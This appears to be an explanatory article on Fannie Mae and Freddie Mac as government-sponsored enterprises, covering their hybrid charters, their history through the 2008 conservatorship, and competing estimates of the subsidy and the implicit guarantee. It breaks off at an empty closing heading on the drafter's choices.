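# Government-Sponsored Enterprises: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Hazards of Hybrid Public-Private Charters

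## What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are and how they came to be

Fannie Mae (the Federal National Mortgage Association) and Freddie Mac (the Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation) are American companies that buy home loans from banks and other lenders. Neither lends to homebuyers. Congress created both to keep money available for mortgages across the country. They are government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs, which are companies owned by private shareholders that have a federal charter, special legal privileges and a public purpose set by Congress.

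About eleven years after the 2008 crisis, Frame and Tracy estimated in *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed almost half of all outstanding home mortgage debt. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2009) that their debts and other obligations came to $5.4 trillion in September 2008, when their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both because it feared their failure would harm the financial system. FHFA still controls them as of December 2026.

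A hybrid charter is a founding law that combines private ownership with public privileges and duties. Congress wrote two of them for mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though Fannie Mae began as an ordinary government agency.

### The legal form

*Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)* (Kosar, 2008) sets out the definition of a GSE that Congress adopted in a 1990 budget law. The company must have a federal charter and private owners, who must elect a majority of the board. It must be a financial institution that makes or guarantees loans for limited purposes, such as providing credit to one sector of the economy. Its borrowing is not backed by the "full faith and credit" of the United States, the government's binding promise to pay. It has no power to tax or regulate, it cannot commit the government's money, and its staff are not federal employees.

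The definition is easier to follow next to the alternatives.

| | Federal agency | Government corporation | GSE | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Federal Housing Administration | Ginnie Mae | Fannie Mae before September 2008 | A homebuilder |
| Who owns it | The government | The government | Private shareholders | Private shareholders |
| Who chooses its leaders | The president or a department head, often with Senate confirmation | The government | Shareholders elect most of the board | Shareholders elect the board |
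| Whose budget it sits in | The federal budget | The federal budget | Its own accounts | Its own accounts |
| Who bears losses | Taxpayers | Its own revenues, then taxpayers | In law, shareholders and then creditors | Shareholders and then creditors |

An agency works inside the federal chain of command and is subject to civil service and procurement laws unless Congress exempts it. *Federal Government Corporations* (Kosar 2009) defines a government corporation as an agency that provides a market-oriented service and must bring in revenues that roughly cover its spending. Ginnie Mae, the Government National Mortgage Association, is the obvious comparison for Fannie Mae. It sits within the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and charges a fee to guarantee securities made from government-insured mortgages. The full faith and credit of the United States backs its guarantee.

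A GSE is outside that chain. Kosar calls it an "instrumentality" of the United States, one that the government supervises but does not directly manage. It cannot change its own charter or act against the charter's intent. Within those limits, its managers answer first to its owners.

The legal definition is least helpful on the question of losses. Kosar notes that some scholars object that the 1990 wording omits an essential feature, the implicit guarantee. This is investors' belief that the government will pay a company's debts even though no law requires it to. Legally, a GSE's creditors have no more claim on the government than a homebuilder's do, but they lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at rates close to the government's own, and in 2008 the government did protect them.

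The federal takeover also made it less clear whether the two companies are public or private. FHFA now holds their shareholders' powers and has appointed their boards. Federal budget offices classify the companies differently. *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget*, a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper, explains that CBO regards them as effectively part of the government and projects their costs as it would a federal agency's. The White House budget office still classifies them as nongovernmental and records only the cash that passes between them and the Treasury.

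Congress has used the form for other borrowers too:

- The Federal Home Loan Banks, which date from 1932, are regional banks that lend to the mortgage lenders that own them.
- The Farm Credit System is a cooperative that lends to farmers, who own it; in 1988 the government authorized $8 billion to rescue it.
- Farmer Mac (the Federal Agricultural Mortgage Corporation) is an investor-owned company for farm mortgages.
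- Sallie Mae (the Student Loan Marketing Association) dealt in student loans until it gave up its GSE status in 2004 and became a fully private company.

Kosar counts two more GSEs, the Financing Corporation and the Resolution Funding Corporation. Both are shells that raise money and have no real business. Congress gave them GSE status so that their funding would not appear as federal borrowing.

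### Two ways to handle a $300,000 mortgage

Suppose a bank lends a family $300,000 for thirty years. If the bank keeps the loan, most of that money stays tied up for decades. So it sells the loan to Fannie Mae and uses the cash to make another loan. The market where lenders sell their home loans is called the secondary mortgage market. For Fannie Mae to buy a loan, the amount must be within a legal limit ($417,000 in most of the country in 2009), and a borrower who puts down less than 20 percent normally needs private mortgage insurance.

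Fannie Mae now has a choice. The rates and fees below are illustrative and exclude operating costs and the fee for collecting the monthly payments.

Fannie Mae can pool the family's loan with many others and sell investors a mortgage-backed security, a bond paid from the pool. The family's interest comes to about $18,000 in the first year. Fannie Mae keeps a guarantee fee for covering defaults on the loans and passes the rest to the investors. The industry quotes these fees in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 50 basis points, the fee is $1,500 a year and the investors receive $16,500. If the family stops paying, Fannie Mae pays the investors what they are owed, but the investors bear the loss if market interest rates jump, because their bond then pays less than new ones do.

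Fannie Mae can instead keep the loan in its retained portfolio, the loans and securities it owns and finances with its own debt. Suppose it puts in $7,500 of its own money and borrows the other $292,500 at 5 percent. Each year it collects $18,000 in interest and pays its bondholders $14,625, which leaves $3,375, more than twice the guarantee fee. It still bears the risk of default, but it now also bears the risk that interest rates will change. If its bonds are short-term and it has to replace them when rates are at 8 percent, it pays $23,400 a year to finance a loan that earns $18,000.

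The $7,500 in this example is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. At a loss of $5,400 a year, it lasts about seventeen months. In 1992 Congress set the minimum capital at 2.5 percent for loans in the portfolio, which gives the $7,500, and at 0.45 percent for loans in guaranteed securities, which would be $1,350 on this loan. The Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse*, an article by a former chief executive of Freddie Mac, contrasts both percentages with the 4 percent that international standards of the time required of banks, or $12,000 here. If the family defaults and the sale of the house leaves a $30,000 loss, that loss uses up the minimum capital behind about 22 guaranteed loans. Having so little capital does no harm in good years, when very few families default, but it matters when house prices fall everywhere at once.

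Bond buyers would normally demand a higher interest rate from a company with so little capital, which would give its managers a reason to raise more capital or buy safer loans. Bondholders who expect the government to rescue them don't need to demand that higher rate. The result is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Shareholders keep the profit if riskier loans pay off, but if the loans fail, they lose their capital and others bear any remaining loss. GAO reports that critics had made this argument about the two companies for years before 2008. Shareholders also have a reason to be cautious, since they have a good deal to lose if a very profitable company with a single competitor collapses. Which incentive was stronger is an empirical question.

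### From agency to shareholder company, 1938 to 1992

Before the 1930s the federal government had no direct part in housing finance. A typical borrower put down about half the price of the house, borrowed for ten years or less and owed a large payment at the end, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *A Brief History of the Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises*. Most borrowers took out a new loan to make that payment, but the Depression closed thousands of the banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) that would have made those loans. By early 1933 between a fifth and a quarter of the nation's home mortgage debt was in default.

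Congress created the Federal Home Loan Banks in 1932 to lend to thrifts. In 1934 it created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured lenders against default on a new kind of mortgage that borrowers paid down gradually over up to twenty years. The insurance reduced the lender's risk, but the lender's money was still tied up for the length of the loan. The same 1934 law therefore allowed for privately owned national mortgage associations that would buy and sell mortgages. The association that became Fannie Mae was founded in 1938, but as a public body within the FHA. It bought FHA-insured loans so that lenders would have cash to make new ones. In 1948 Congress also let it buy loans guaranteed by the Veterans Administration (VA).

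Fannie Mae first took private capital under the Charter Act of 1954. According to *Fannie and Freddie* (Michel and Ligon, 2013), President Eisenhower's stated aim was for capital from the lenders who used Fannie Mae to gradually replace the government's investment. Each lender that sold it a mortgage had to buy some of its common stock, which carried no votes. The government held the preferred stock and remained the majority owner. The Act also required Fannie Mae to make mortgages easier to sell and to support the mortgage market when the economy was under threat, duties that later charters kept. In exchange, the Act exempted it from state and local taxes other than property tax.

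Fannie Mae's purchases grew a great deal over the next decade and a half to meet demand. Federal rules capped the interest that banks and thrifts could pay depositors, and other rules kept them from branching across state lines, so mortgage money could be scarce in one region and plentiful in another. Fannie Mae evened out these differences by buying mortgages nationwide.

Fannie Mae's growth became awkward when the government changed its budget accounting. In 1967 a commission appointed by President Johnson proposed replacing several competing federal budgets with a single, comprehensive one. It also proposed leaving government-sponsored enterprises out of the totals, according to a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. The government adopted the unified budget in 1968, beginning with the budget for 1969, according to the Office of Management and Budget. A cash budget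 counts money paid for a mortgage as spending that year, even though the government receives an asset of about the same value. Fannie Mae's purchases would therefore have added to the deficit if the government still owned it, but not if it were privately owned, at a time when the administration was paying for both the Vietnam War and the Great Society social programs.

The Housing and Urban Development Act of 1968 split Fannie Mae in two. One part, Ginnie Mae, stayed in the government as a corporation within HUD. The other kept the name Fannie Mae and became a company owned by private shareholders, off the federal budget but overseen by HUD. *Government Policy, Housing, and the Origins of Securitization, 1780–1968* (Quinn, 2010) describes the new Fannie Mae as "privately owned but federally supported".

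GAO attributes the view that Fannie Mae's ownership was changed for budget reasons to "some financial analysts". The former Freddie Mac chief executive writing for the Furman Center says outright that the administration wanted Fannie Mae's debt off the federal books and its borrowing costs kept as close as possible to what they had been under the Treasury. This stronger version fits the facts better, because after 1968 Fannie Mae had new owners and its debts were recorded elsewhere, but it still mainly bought FHA and VA loans, as it had before.

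The two aims, getting the debt out of the federal budget and keeping mortgage rates low, also conflicted, which explains much of the charter's odd design. Moving the debt off the budget required private owners. But investors charge a private company more than they charge the Treasury, and homebuyers would have paid the difference through higher mortgage rates. Congress therefore gave the company privileges, including a credit line at the Treasury, that made its bonds look as much as possible like public ones.

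Congress created Freddie Mac two years later, in the Emergency Home Finance Act of 1970, to buy mortgages from thrifts that were losing deposits. Interest rates were rising, and thrifts could not legally raise the rates they paid on deposits to match, so savers moved their money elsewhere. That left the thrifts with less and less money to fund the long-term mortgages they held. The act also allowed both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy "conventional" mortgages, which have no federal insurance or guarantee, and this opened a much bigger market to them.

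The sources differ on who first owned Freddie Mac. GAO says it was the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the thrifts' regulator. The FHFA Office of Inspector General says the Federal Home Loan Banks owned it and supplied its first $100 million, which makes its account more likely. Either way, Freddie Mac belonged to the thrift industry's own institutions, and it acted in the thrifts' interest. In 1971 it issued the first security backed by conventional mortgages. For most of the next two decades it sold nearly all the mortgages it bought to investors, which moved the interest-rate risk from the thrifts to those investors. Fannie Mae bought its first conventional loans in 1972 and continued to hold the loans it bought.

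Interest rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s. As in the 8 percent example above, Fannie Mae's old loans earned less than its new debt cost. Its net worth fell to minus $11 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011). Freddie Mac, which used the other method with the same kind of mortgages in the same economy, was largely unaffected. The government helped Fannie Mae through with tax benefits and lenient supervision, and rates eventually came down. Fannie Mae issued its first mortgage-backed securities in 1981.

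Many thrifts did not recover. By 1989 the federal fund that insured their deposits was insolvent, and the cleanup eventually cost taxpayers about $125 billion. That year's rescue law abolished the Bank Board and overhauled thrift regulation, removing much of the structure around which Congress had designed Freddie Mac. It also turned Freddie Mac into an ordinary shareholder corporation on Fannie Mae's model.

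After that, Freddie Mac began to keep more of the mortgages it bought, a practice that had nearly ruined Fannie Mae in the early 1980s, when Freddie Mac came through unharmed. By 2000 its portfolio stood at $392 billion, against $838 billion of outstanding securities, according to figures the Furman Center article takes from the company's annual report. A plausible explanation is the change of owners. Thrifts already had more interest-rate risk than they could handle and gained nothing if Freddie Mac took on more. Outside shareholders did not have that problem, and they received the wider margin on retained loans. The timing alone can't prove this, because Fannie Mae's portfolio was also growing quickly in those years, though its ownership had not changed since 1968.

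By 1992 Congress had concluded that the two companies were a risk to taxpayers and that HUD, which had not routinely examined their finances, was not monitoring them. The 1992 Act created a separate regulator for their safety and soundness, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and set minimum capital requirements and annual goals for loans to lower-income borrowers.

### Timeline, 1992 to 2026

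- **1990s to 2003.** The two companies' combined mortgage portfolios grew from $136 billion in 1990 to $1.6 trillion in 2003, by the Congressional Research Service's figures.
- **2003 and 2004.** OFHEO found improper accounting at Freddie Mac and then at Fannie Mae.
- **2004 to 2007.** Both companies bought large volumes of loans with thin proof of the borrower's income, and securities backed by subprime loans, which carry a high risk of default.
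- **July 2005.** A push by the Federal Reserve and the Bush administration for a law to limit the portfolios failed in Congress.
- **30 July 2008.** The Housing and Economic Recovery Act became law and replaced OFHEO with FHFA.
- **6 September 2008.** FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, in which a public official controls a troubled company and keeps it running, without liquidating it. A day later the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion, and in 2009 it doubled the sum.
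- **August 2012.** The Treasury and FHFA changed the terms of the rescue so that nearly all of the two companies' profits went to the Treasury (the "net worth sweep").
- **September 2019.** The Treasury published a plan to return the companies to private control. Soon afterward, as the Cato Institute recounts, it agreed with FHFA to let Fannie Mae build up $25 billion of capital and Freddie Mac $20 billion.
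- **2020.** FHFA issued a new capital rule that called for an estimated $300 billion or more from the two together.
- **June 2026.** President Trump said that a public sale of shares was still under consideration, according to Wolak (2026), in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*.
- **20 October 2026.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after", as Mueller (2026), in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, reported.
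- **16 November 2026.** The push to privatize had fallen apart, according to Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. The conservatorships were by then in their nineteenth year.

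## Deciding what the charter grants and what the implied guarantee is worth

Most of the legal privileges that Congress gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac look minor individually, but together they convinced bond buyers that the government would pay the companies' debts. By 2000, that belief was worth about ten times as much as the exemptions with a direct cash value.

### The privileges

The Treasury could lend each company up to $2.25 billion, a small sum for companies of their size. The full credit line equaled about a third of one percent of Fannie Mae's $675 billion of assets at the end of 2000. According to the Furman Center article, investors still cared about the credit line, partly for its symbolic importance, since no ordinary mortgage lender had one.

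Both companies paid federal income tax but no state or local income tax. *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a May 2001 CBO study by Lucas and Phaup, estimated that this saved Fannie Mae $479 million and Freddie Mac $283 million in 2000. The companies were also exempt from the rule that a company selling bonds to the public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), disclose the risks and pay a fee. In 2000, Fannie Mae saved $85 million in fees and Freddie Mac $67 million, and each saved about $13 million more on credit ratings.

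Bank rules favored the companies' bonds. Federally chartered banks and thrifts could buy them without limit. Phaup (1996), in *Assessing the Public Costs and Benefits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, an earlier CBO study, notes that banks needed less than half as much capital against the companies' mortgage-backed securities as against private ones. The Federal Reserve could buy the companies' bonds to steer interest rates, and it accepted them as collateral for loans to banks. It also handled payments on them, as it does for Treasury debt. Banks could pledge the bonds as security for the federal government's deposits.

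The president appointed a minority of each company's directors, which gave the companies another visible tie to the government that ordinary companies lacked. Those seats did not give the government control, because shareholders elected the majority and the executives had a legal duty to manage the company for its owners.

Of the charter's benefits, only the tax exemption and the savings on fees are easy to price. In 2000 they were worth about $940 million to the two companies, less than a tenth of the subsidy that Lucas and Phaup estimated the companies received. The rest came from the government guarantee that investors inferred.

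### Why investors did not believe the disclaimer

Every prospectus for the companies' securities carried a disclaimer. A typical one from Fannie Mae stated that the securities "are not guaranteed by the United States". Treasury Secretary John Snow also told Congress twice in the fall of 2003 that no implicit guarantee existed, according to *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*, a Federal Reserve paper (Passmore, 2005).

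Investors looked at how the government treated the bonds. It accepted them as collateral for its own funds, let federally insured banks buy unlimited amounts, and waived the disclosures meant to protect the public from risky securities. Phaup argues that a government that thought the bonds might default would have done none of this, and that bond buyers reasonably gave the disclaimer of a government guarantee less weight than these legal provisions.

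The bank rules also made the disclaimer harder to honor. If banks may hold unlimited amounts of a company's bonds, many will hold a lot of them, and a default will cause losses at banks whose deposits the government insures. Even if the government refused to pay the company's creditors, it could end up paying those banks' depositors. A drafter who grants this privilege therefore increases the damage a failure would do, as well as sending investors a signal.

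Suppose, with invented numbers, that rescuing a failed company would cost the government $50 billion, and that leaving its creditors unpaid would cost the country $200 billion in bank failures and lost work. While the company is healthy, the government gains by announcing that it will never pay, because worried creditors charge more for risk and the company then takes less of it. Once the company has failed, the announcement can no longer reduce its risk-taking, and the government will choose the $50 billion rescue over the $200 billion loss. Creditors can predict this years in advance, so they lend at low rates whatever officials announce. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, in which the best policy to announce is not the best one to carry out later.

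By the same reasoning, the implied guarantee grows stronger as the company grows. If a small lender's failure would cost the country $3 billion and its rescue would cost $5 billion, the government can let it fail, so its denial of a guarantee is believable. In 1996, Phaup reported a concern that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already become too large for the government to withdraw its backing, because refusing to pay after a collapse could set off a second financial shock.

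Investors could also draw on past experience. Fannie Mae was deeply insolvent in the early 1980s, but investors kept lending to it at relatively low rates. An ordinary company in that condition would have struggled to borrow at any interest rate.

The Farm Credit System, a lending cooperative owned by farmers, offered a clearer precedent because Congress put up money to rescue it. Farm incomes and land prices fell in the 1980s, many farmers could not repay their loans, and the system suffered heavy losses. No law obliged the government to back the system's bonds, but Congress passed the Agricultural Credit Act of 1987, which authorized federally guaranteed bonds to pay for the rescue. President Reagan signed the act in January 1988, and the system's bondholders lost nothing.

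The rescue of the Farm Credit System did not guarantee that Congress would also rescue Fannie Mae. Borrowers owned the Farm Credit System, and distressed farmers had a stronger claim to Congress's sympathy than a mortgage company's shareholders. But buyers of Fannie Mae's bonds could still expect a rescue if they thought Congress feared the effects of a default, which would have touched far more households than a default in farm lending. The government did rescue Fannie Mae in 2008, as those buyers had expected.

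### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac maintained that their status cost taxpayers nothing, since Congress had never appropriated money for it. Phaup answered that a government also spends no cash when it gives an aluminum producer free hydroelectric power, yet it gives away something other companies would pay for. The government's credit standing is valuable in the same way. Phaup compared GSE status to an open-ended gift of capital, because the companies kept their top standing with lenders even when they grew or took more risk, and shareholders kept all the after-tax profit.

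CBO's 2001 estimate begins with what the companies would have paid to borrow without that gift. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, had judged in 1997 and again in February 2001 that their own financial strength merited a rating of AA-minus. CBO hired two economists, Brent Ambrose and Arthur Warga, to compare the interest rates on GSE bonds with those on bonds from 70 large financial firms, 62 of them with ratings around A and only eight around AA. For bonds issued between 1995 and 1999 with a term of roughly a year or more, the GSEs paid 47 basis points less. For short-term debt CBO assumed an advantage of 15 basis points, the middle of the range in a study that Freddie Mac had commissioned. About 20 percent of the debt was short-term once the companies' interest-rate contracts were taken into account, so the average advantage was

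0.80 × 47 + 0.20 × 15 = 40.6,

which rounds to 41 basis points. That is 41 cents a year on every $100 borrowed.

The estimate covers the Federal Home Loan Banks as well as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. During 2000 the three added $227 billion to their outstanding debt. They also replaced the funding for mortgages that borrowers had paid off, which brought the year's newly subsidized debt to $375 billion. An advantage of 0.41 percent on that sum is worth $1.54 billion in the first year. The saving continues for as long as the mortgages last, about seven years on average, and shrinks as borrowers repay. Lucas and Phaup discounted the future savings at 6.3 percent, the GSEs' own borrowing cost, and arrived at a total of $8.8 billion.

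For mortgage-backed securities they had no equally good comparison. Private issuers protect their investors in other ways, such as selling a second class of securities that takes losses first, and the value of that protection is hard to observe. Lucas and Phaup therefore added up the benefit from its parts. They assumed that borrowers gained 25 basis points, as they did on other mortgages the companies financed, and that the companies kept another 5 in higher guarantee fees. The resulting 30 basis points were worth $3.6 billion on the year's new guarantees. This is the softer part of the estimate, because it depends on the figure for borrowers being right. The tax and fee exemptions added $1.2 billion:

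$8.8 billion + $3.6 billion + $1.2 billion = $13.6 billion.

To estimate how much of the benefit reached homebuyers, CBO compared rates on conforming mortgages, which are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, with rates on larger "jumbo" mortgages. In 2000 the conforming limit for a single-family house was $252,700. After statistical adjustments, jumbo rates were 22 basis points higher. CBO raised the estimate to 25 basis points because the Federal Home Loan Banks were lowering jumbo rates slightly. On the $300,000 loan in the earlier example, that would save the family about $750 in the first year.

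Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received $10.6 billion of the $13.6 billion. They passed $6.7 billion on to borrowers and kept $3.9 billion, or 37 percent of their own subsidy. *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs*, the CBO director's testimony to Congress (Crippen 2001), puts the share they kept at about 30 percent because it divides the same $3.9 billion by the total for all three GSEs. A little over half of that total, $7.0 billion, reached conforming borrowers, including $0.3 billion through the Federal Home Loan Banks. The other $2.7 billion of the banks' subsidy went to their owners and other customers.

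The split per dollar matters more to a drafter than the total. If borrowers gained 25 basis points either way, the companies kept 16 on mortgages they financed with debt (41 minus 25) but only 5 on mortgages they turned into securities (30 minus 25). On $100 million of loans, that is $160,000 a year compared with $50,000. The retained portfolio also carried more risk, so some of the difference was compensation for bearing it. Even so, the charter rewarded the companies for financing mortgages the riskier way, and their portfolios were growing faster than their guarantees.

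Congress never voted on the size of the subsidy. CBO estimated it at $6.8 billion in 1995, $15.6 billion in 1999 and $13.6 billion in 2000. It rose and fell with how much new business the companies chose to do. It also grew when frightened investors rushed into securities that looked like government debt. This widened the companies' borrowing advantage, and they appear to have used it to buy more mortgages.

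The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Raising or lowering the borrowing advantage by 15 basis points, which is within the statistical error, would raise or lower the 2000 total by $3.2 billion. If borrowers gained only 15 basis points, their share would fall by $3.4 billion, or nearly half. If the debt issued in 2000 is treated as permanent, because the companies almost always replaced old debt with new, the total rises to $19.1 billion.

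### The companies' replies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had disputed CBO's figures since 1996, when Phaup estimated that they kept nearly one dollar of subsidy for every two they passed on. Some of their criticisms were right. The 1996 study had assumed that their borrowing advantage was the same on short-term debt as on long-term debt, and that it was 105 basis points on callable bonds, which the issuer can repay early, compared with 46 basis points on other bonds. CBO dropped both assumptions in 2001.

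Fannie Mae also argued that competition forced it to pass on the whole subsidy, citing its own estimate that the two companies held only 22.7 percent of the country's fixed-rate single-family mortgages. The estimate's market total included jumbo loans, which the companies could not buy, and loans that federal agencies already insured, while the companies' share excluded the mortgages behind their guaranteed securities. Lucas and Phaup corrected for these problems and found that the companies financed or guaranteed $2.0 trillion of a $2.8 trillion market, or 71 percent. Fannie Mae's estimate was therefore not evidence of strong competition, though two companies with that large a share may still compete hard with each other.

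The companies had a better argument about liquidity, the ease with which investors can sell a bond. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sold huge volumes of debt in every maturity from a few days to thirty years, which made it easy to trade, and investors accept a lower interest rate on such debt. To the extent that the lower rate came from good management, it was not a subsidy. CBO replied that the large firms in its comparison also worked to make their bonds liquid, and that the guarantee was the main reason investors traded GSE debt so freely. CBO's reply is plausible, but comparing interest rates cannot separate the two causes, and CBO acknowledged that its estimate would be too high if the companies were partly right.

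Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also wanted credit for lower rates on mortgages that other lenders financed. CBO agreed that those rates fell but pointed out that the other lenders bore the cost through lower income. By 2000 the point made little difference, because the two companies' conforming business was growing by more than the whole conforming market.

Crippen told Congress that the companies were comparing what they received with what borrowers received, while Congress needed to know whether borrowers could get the same benefit if shareholders kept less. He suggested that Congress could charge for the guarantee, limit the companies' portfolios or let other financial firms bid for the charters.

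### The subsidy inside the share price

Passmore asked how much of the two companies' stock market value came from their ties to the government. Passmore counted everything they already had outstanding and their expected growth over the next 25 years, whereas CBO had counted one year's new business.

Passmore started with a combined company that had $1.4 trillion of debt. An interest-rate advantage of 40 basis points on that debt saved $5.6 billion a year. He added a small amount for guaranteed securities and the value of the tax and fee exemptions, projected the sums forward in 1,998 simulations, and discounted them at the return shareholders would expect. The median value of the subsidy was $149 billion, and 80 percent of the simulations fell between $122 billion and $182 billion. Homeowners received $33 billion of the median figure, and the government recovered part of the rest through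 taxes. Shareholders kept about $79 billion, roughly two-thirds of the companies' stock market value of $119 billion.

These totals depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. Passmore assumed that the companies' business would eventually grow as fast as the mortgage market, and set that rate at about 8.5 percent a year, the market's average over the previous ten years. Housing grew strongly in that decade, and a lower rate would have produced a smaller estimate of the subsidy.

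Passmore and CBO give similar estimates of the borrowing advantage, 40 and 41 basis points, but disagree about how much of it reached homebuyers. Passmore relied on research with two colleagues, Shane Sherlund and Gillian Burgess, which used mortgage survey data from April 1997 to May 2003 and found that only 16.4 percent of the advantage reached homebuyers. That is about 6.6 basis points, or just under $200 a year on a $300,000 loan, compared with CBO's estimate of 25 basis points, or $750 a year. Passmore estimated that a typical conforming borrower in 2002 saved $63 a year after tax.

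Both estimates start from the gap between jumbo and conforming rates. CBO adjusted the gap and attributed all of it to the GSEs. Passmore and colleagues tried to remove the effect of other causes. People who borrow slightly more than the conforming loan limit could often get under it with a slightly larger down payment, and those who don't may differ from other borrowers in ways visible to lenders but not to researchers. If lenders charge them more for that reason, part of the gap is not due to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

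Shareholders keep about 78 percent of the subsidy before tax in Passmore's median case ($149 billion less $33 billion, divided by $149 billion), against 37 percent in CBO's. Replacing CBO's 25 basis points with Passmore's 6.6 in CBO's calculation produces nearly the same 78 percent. The dispute is therefore about how much the GSEs lower mortgage rates, an effect that is small, hard to measure and uncertain even in Passmore's account, where the standard deviation is 3.2 basis points.

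Fannie Mae published several critiques of both estimates. One objection was that Passmore should have counted the lower rate on every conforming mortgage, including those the companies never bought. Passmore replied that a lender who gets a better price for the loans it sells to Fannie Mae has no reason to pass the gain on to customers whose loans it sells elsewhere. CBO disagreed with Passmore on this point because it believed the companies had lowered rates across the conforming market.

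The Furman Center article supports a position between the two. Its author, the former Freddie Mac chief executive, explains that when the company issued a mortgage-backed security, it charged lenders the low interest rate that investors accepted plus its guarantee fee. The benefit of the implied guarantee on those securities therefore passed to lenders automatically, and competition among them passed most of it to homebuyers. By contrast, an internal Freddie Mac analysis found that virtually all the retained portfolio's profit came from cheap debt and little or none from investing skill, and the author believes that almost none of that profit went into lower mortgage rates. If this is right, homebuyers' share of the benefit depended mainly on which of the two businesses was growing.

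The same article estimates that cheap debt was worth $5.4 billion to the two companies in 2005, just over half of their pre-tax profit of $10.1 billion. Adding the benefit of their low capital requirements, it estimates that shareholders and managers received roughly $10 billion that year. That total assumes that half of the capital benefit on guaranteed securities never reached homebuyers, though the author concedes that nobody can determine the actual share.

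A subsidy built into the share price is also hard to withdraw. Someone who bought Fannie Mae stock in 2003 paid for the expected subsidy in advance. That buyer would earn only an ordinary return if the subsidy continued and would lose heavily if Congress ended it, so they had good reason to oppose reform.

### Pricing the guarantee as insurance

The estimates so far measure what the companies gained. Taxpayers may care more about what the guarantee is likely to cost them, and economists can estimate that by treating the guarantee as an insurance policy.

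Suppose a company must repay $100 billion on a certain date. If its assets are then worth $105 billion, it pays its creditors and the guarantor owes nothing. If they are worth $90 billion, the guarantor pays the missing $10 billion. This payoff is the same as that of a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance, and finance has standard methods for valuing one. With D for the debt due, A for the value of the assets on the due date, r for the risk-free interest rate and T for the time until then, the guarantee is worth

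G = e^(−rT) × E[max(D − A, 0)].

The bracket is the shortfall, or zero if there is none. E is its average over the possible outcomes, with extra weight on bad ones because investors demand payment for bearing losses in bad times. The factor in front converts the result into today's money. It is hard to know what the assets are worth and how much that value swings. Economists infer both from the level and volatility of the company's share price, since shareholders own whatever is left after the debts are paid.

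Lucas and McDonald (2006), in *An options-based approach to evaluating the risk of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, valued the guarantee at $7.9 billion over ten years and $28 billion over 25. The second figure is less than a quarter of the low end of Passmore's range. They also estimated a 0.5 percent chance that the ten-year cost would exceed $74 billion for Fannie Mae, and the same chance that it would exceed $48 billion for Freddie Mac. They concluded that distress at the companies was unlikely to be large enough to disrupt financial markets severely, a judgment that proved wrong in 2008.

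In *Valuing Government Guarantees* (2010), a later version, Lucas and McDonald raised the estimate to $65 billion over 20 years, still using the companies' condition at the end of 2005, when their reported finances looked strong. They calculated that a fair annual premium for the risk would have been 20 to 30 basis points of the companies' liabilities. They also estimated that a 5 percent fall in the value of Fannie Mae's assets would raise the cost of its guarantee by $15 billion, and a 10 percent fall would raise it by $37 billion. A premium that is fair in a good year can therefore be far too low soon afterward if asset values fall.

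In a 2002 paper commissioned by Fannie Mae, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag used an options approach to reach a much lower estimate, concluding that the guarantee would cost the government no more than $200 million. Lucas and McDonald trace much of the difference to the data. The Fannie Mae paper relied on interest rates and loan losses since the Second World War, a fairly calm period, while Lucas and McDonald used the risk reflected in the companies' share prices. They also assumed that the companies' assets would become four times as volatile as the companies neared failure. Such episodes are so rare and brief that they barely show up in past data, but they account for much of the possible loss.

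| Estimate | Who produced or paid for it | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Phaup | CBO | Gain from new business in 2000, including the Federal Home Loan Banks | $13.6 billion |
| Passmore | Federal Reserve economist | Gain over 25 years | $122 billion to $182 billion |
| Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag | Fannie Mae | Cost of defaults to the government | At most $200 million |
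| Lucas and McDonald, 2006 | University economists | Cost of defaults over 25 years | $28 billion |
| Lucas and McDonald, 2010 | University economists | Cost of defaults over 20 years | $65 billion |

In 2006 Lucas and McDonald remarked that few disinterested parties had joined the debate. The companies commissioned many of the studies that found a low cost, while federal bodies produced the ones that found a high cost. This is a reason to examine the assumptions on both sides, and those behind the $200 million estimate are the weakest.

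Even careful option-based estimates are usually lower than estimates based on interest rates. Investors accept lower rates on GSE bonds partly because the bonds are easy to sell and banks need little capital to hold them. These advantages benefit the companies without adding to the expected cost of defaults. A company with a guarantee also has a reason to keep paying its debts when another company would default, because defaulting would end its access to cheap borrowing. But an option model can miss risks that the share price does not yet reflect. A drafter should use the interest-rate estimates to measure what the charter gives away, and start from the option-based ones when setting an insurance premium, allowing for their having been too low.

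### The drafter's choices

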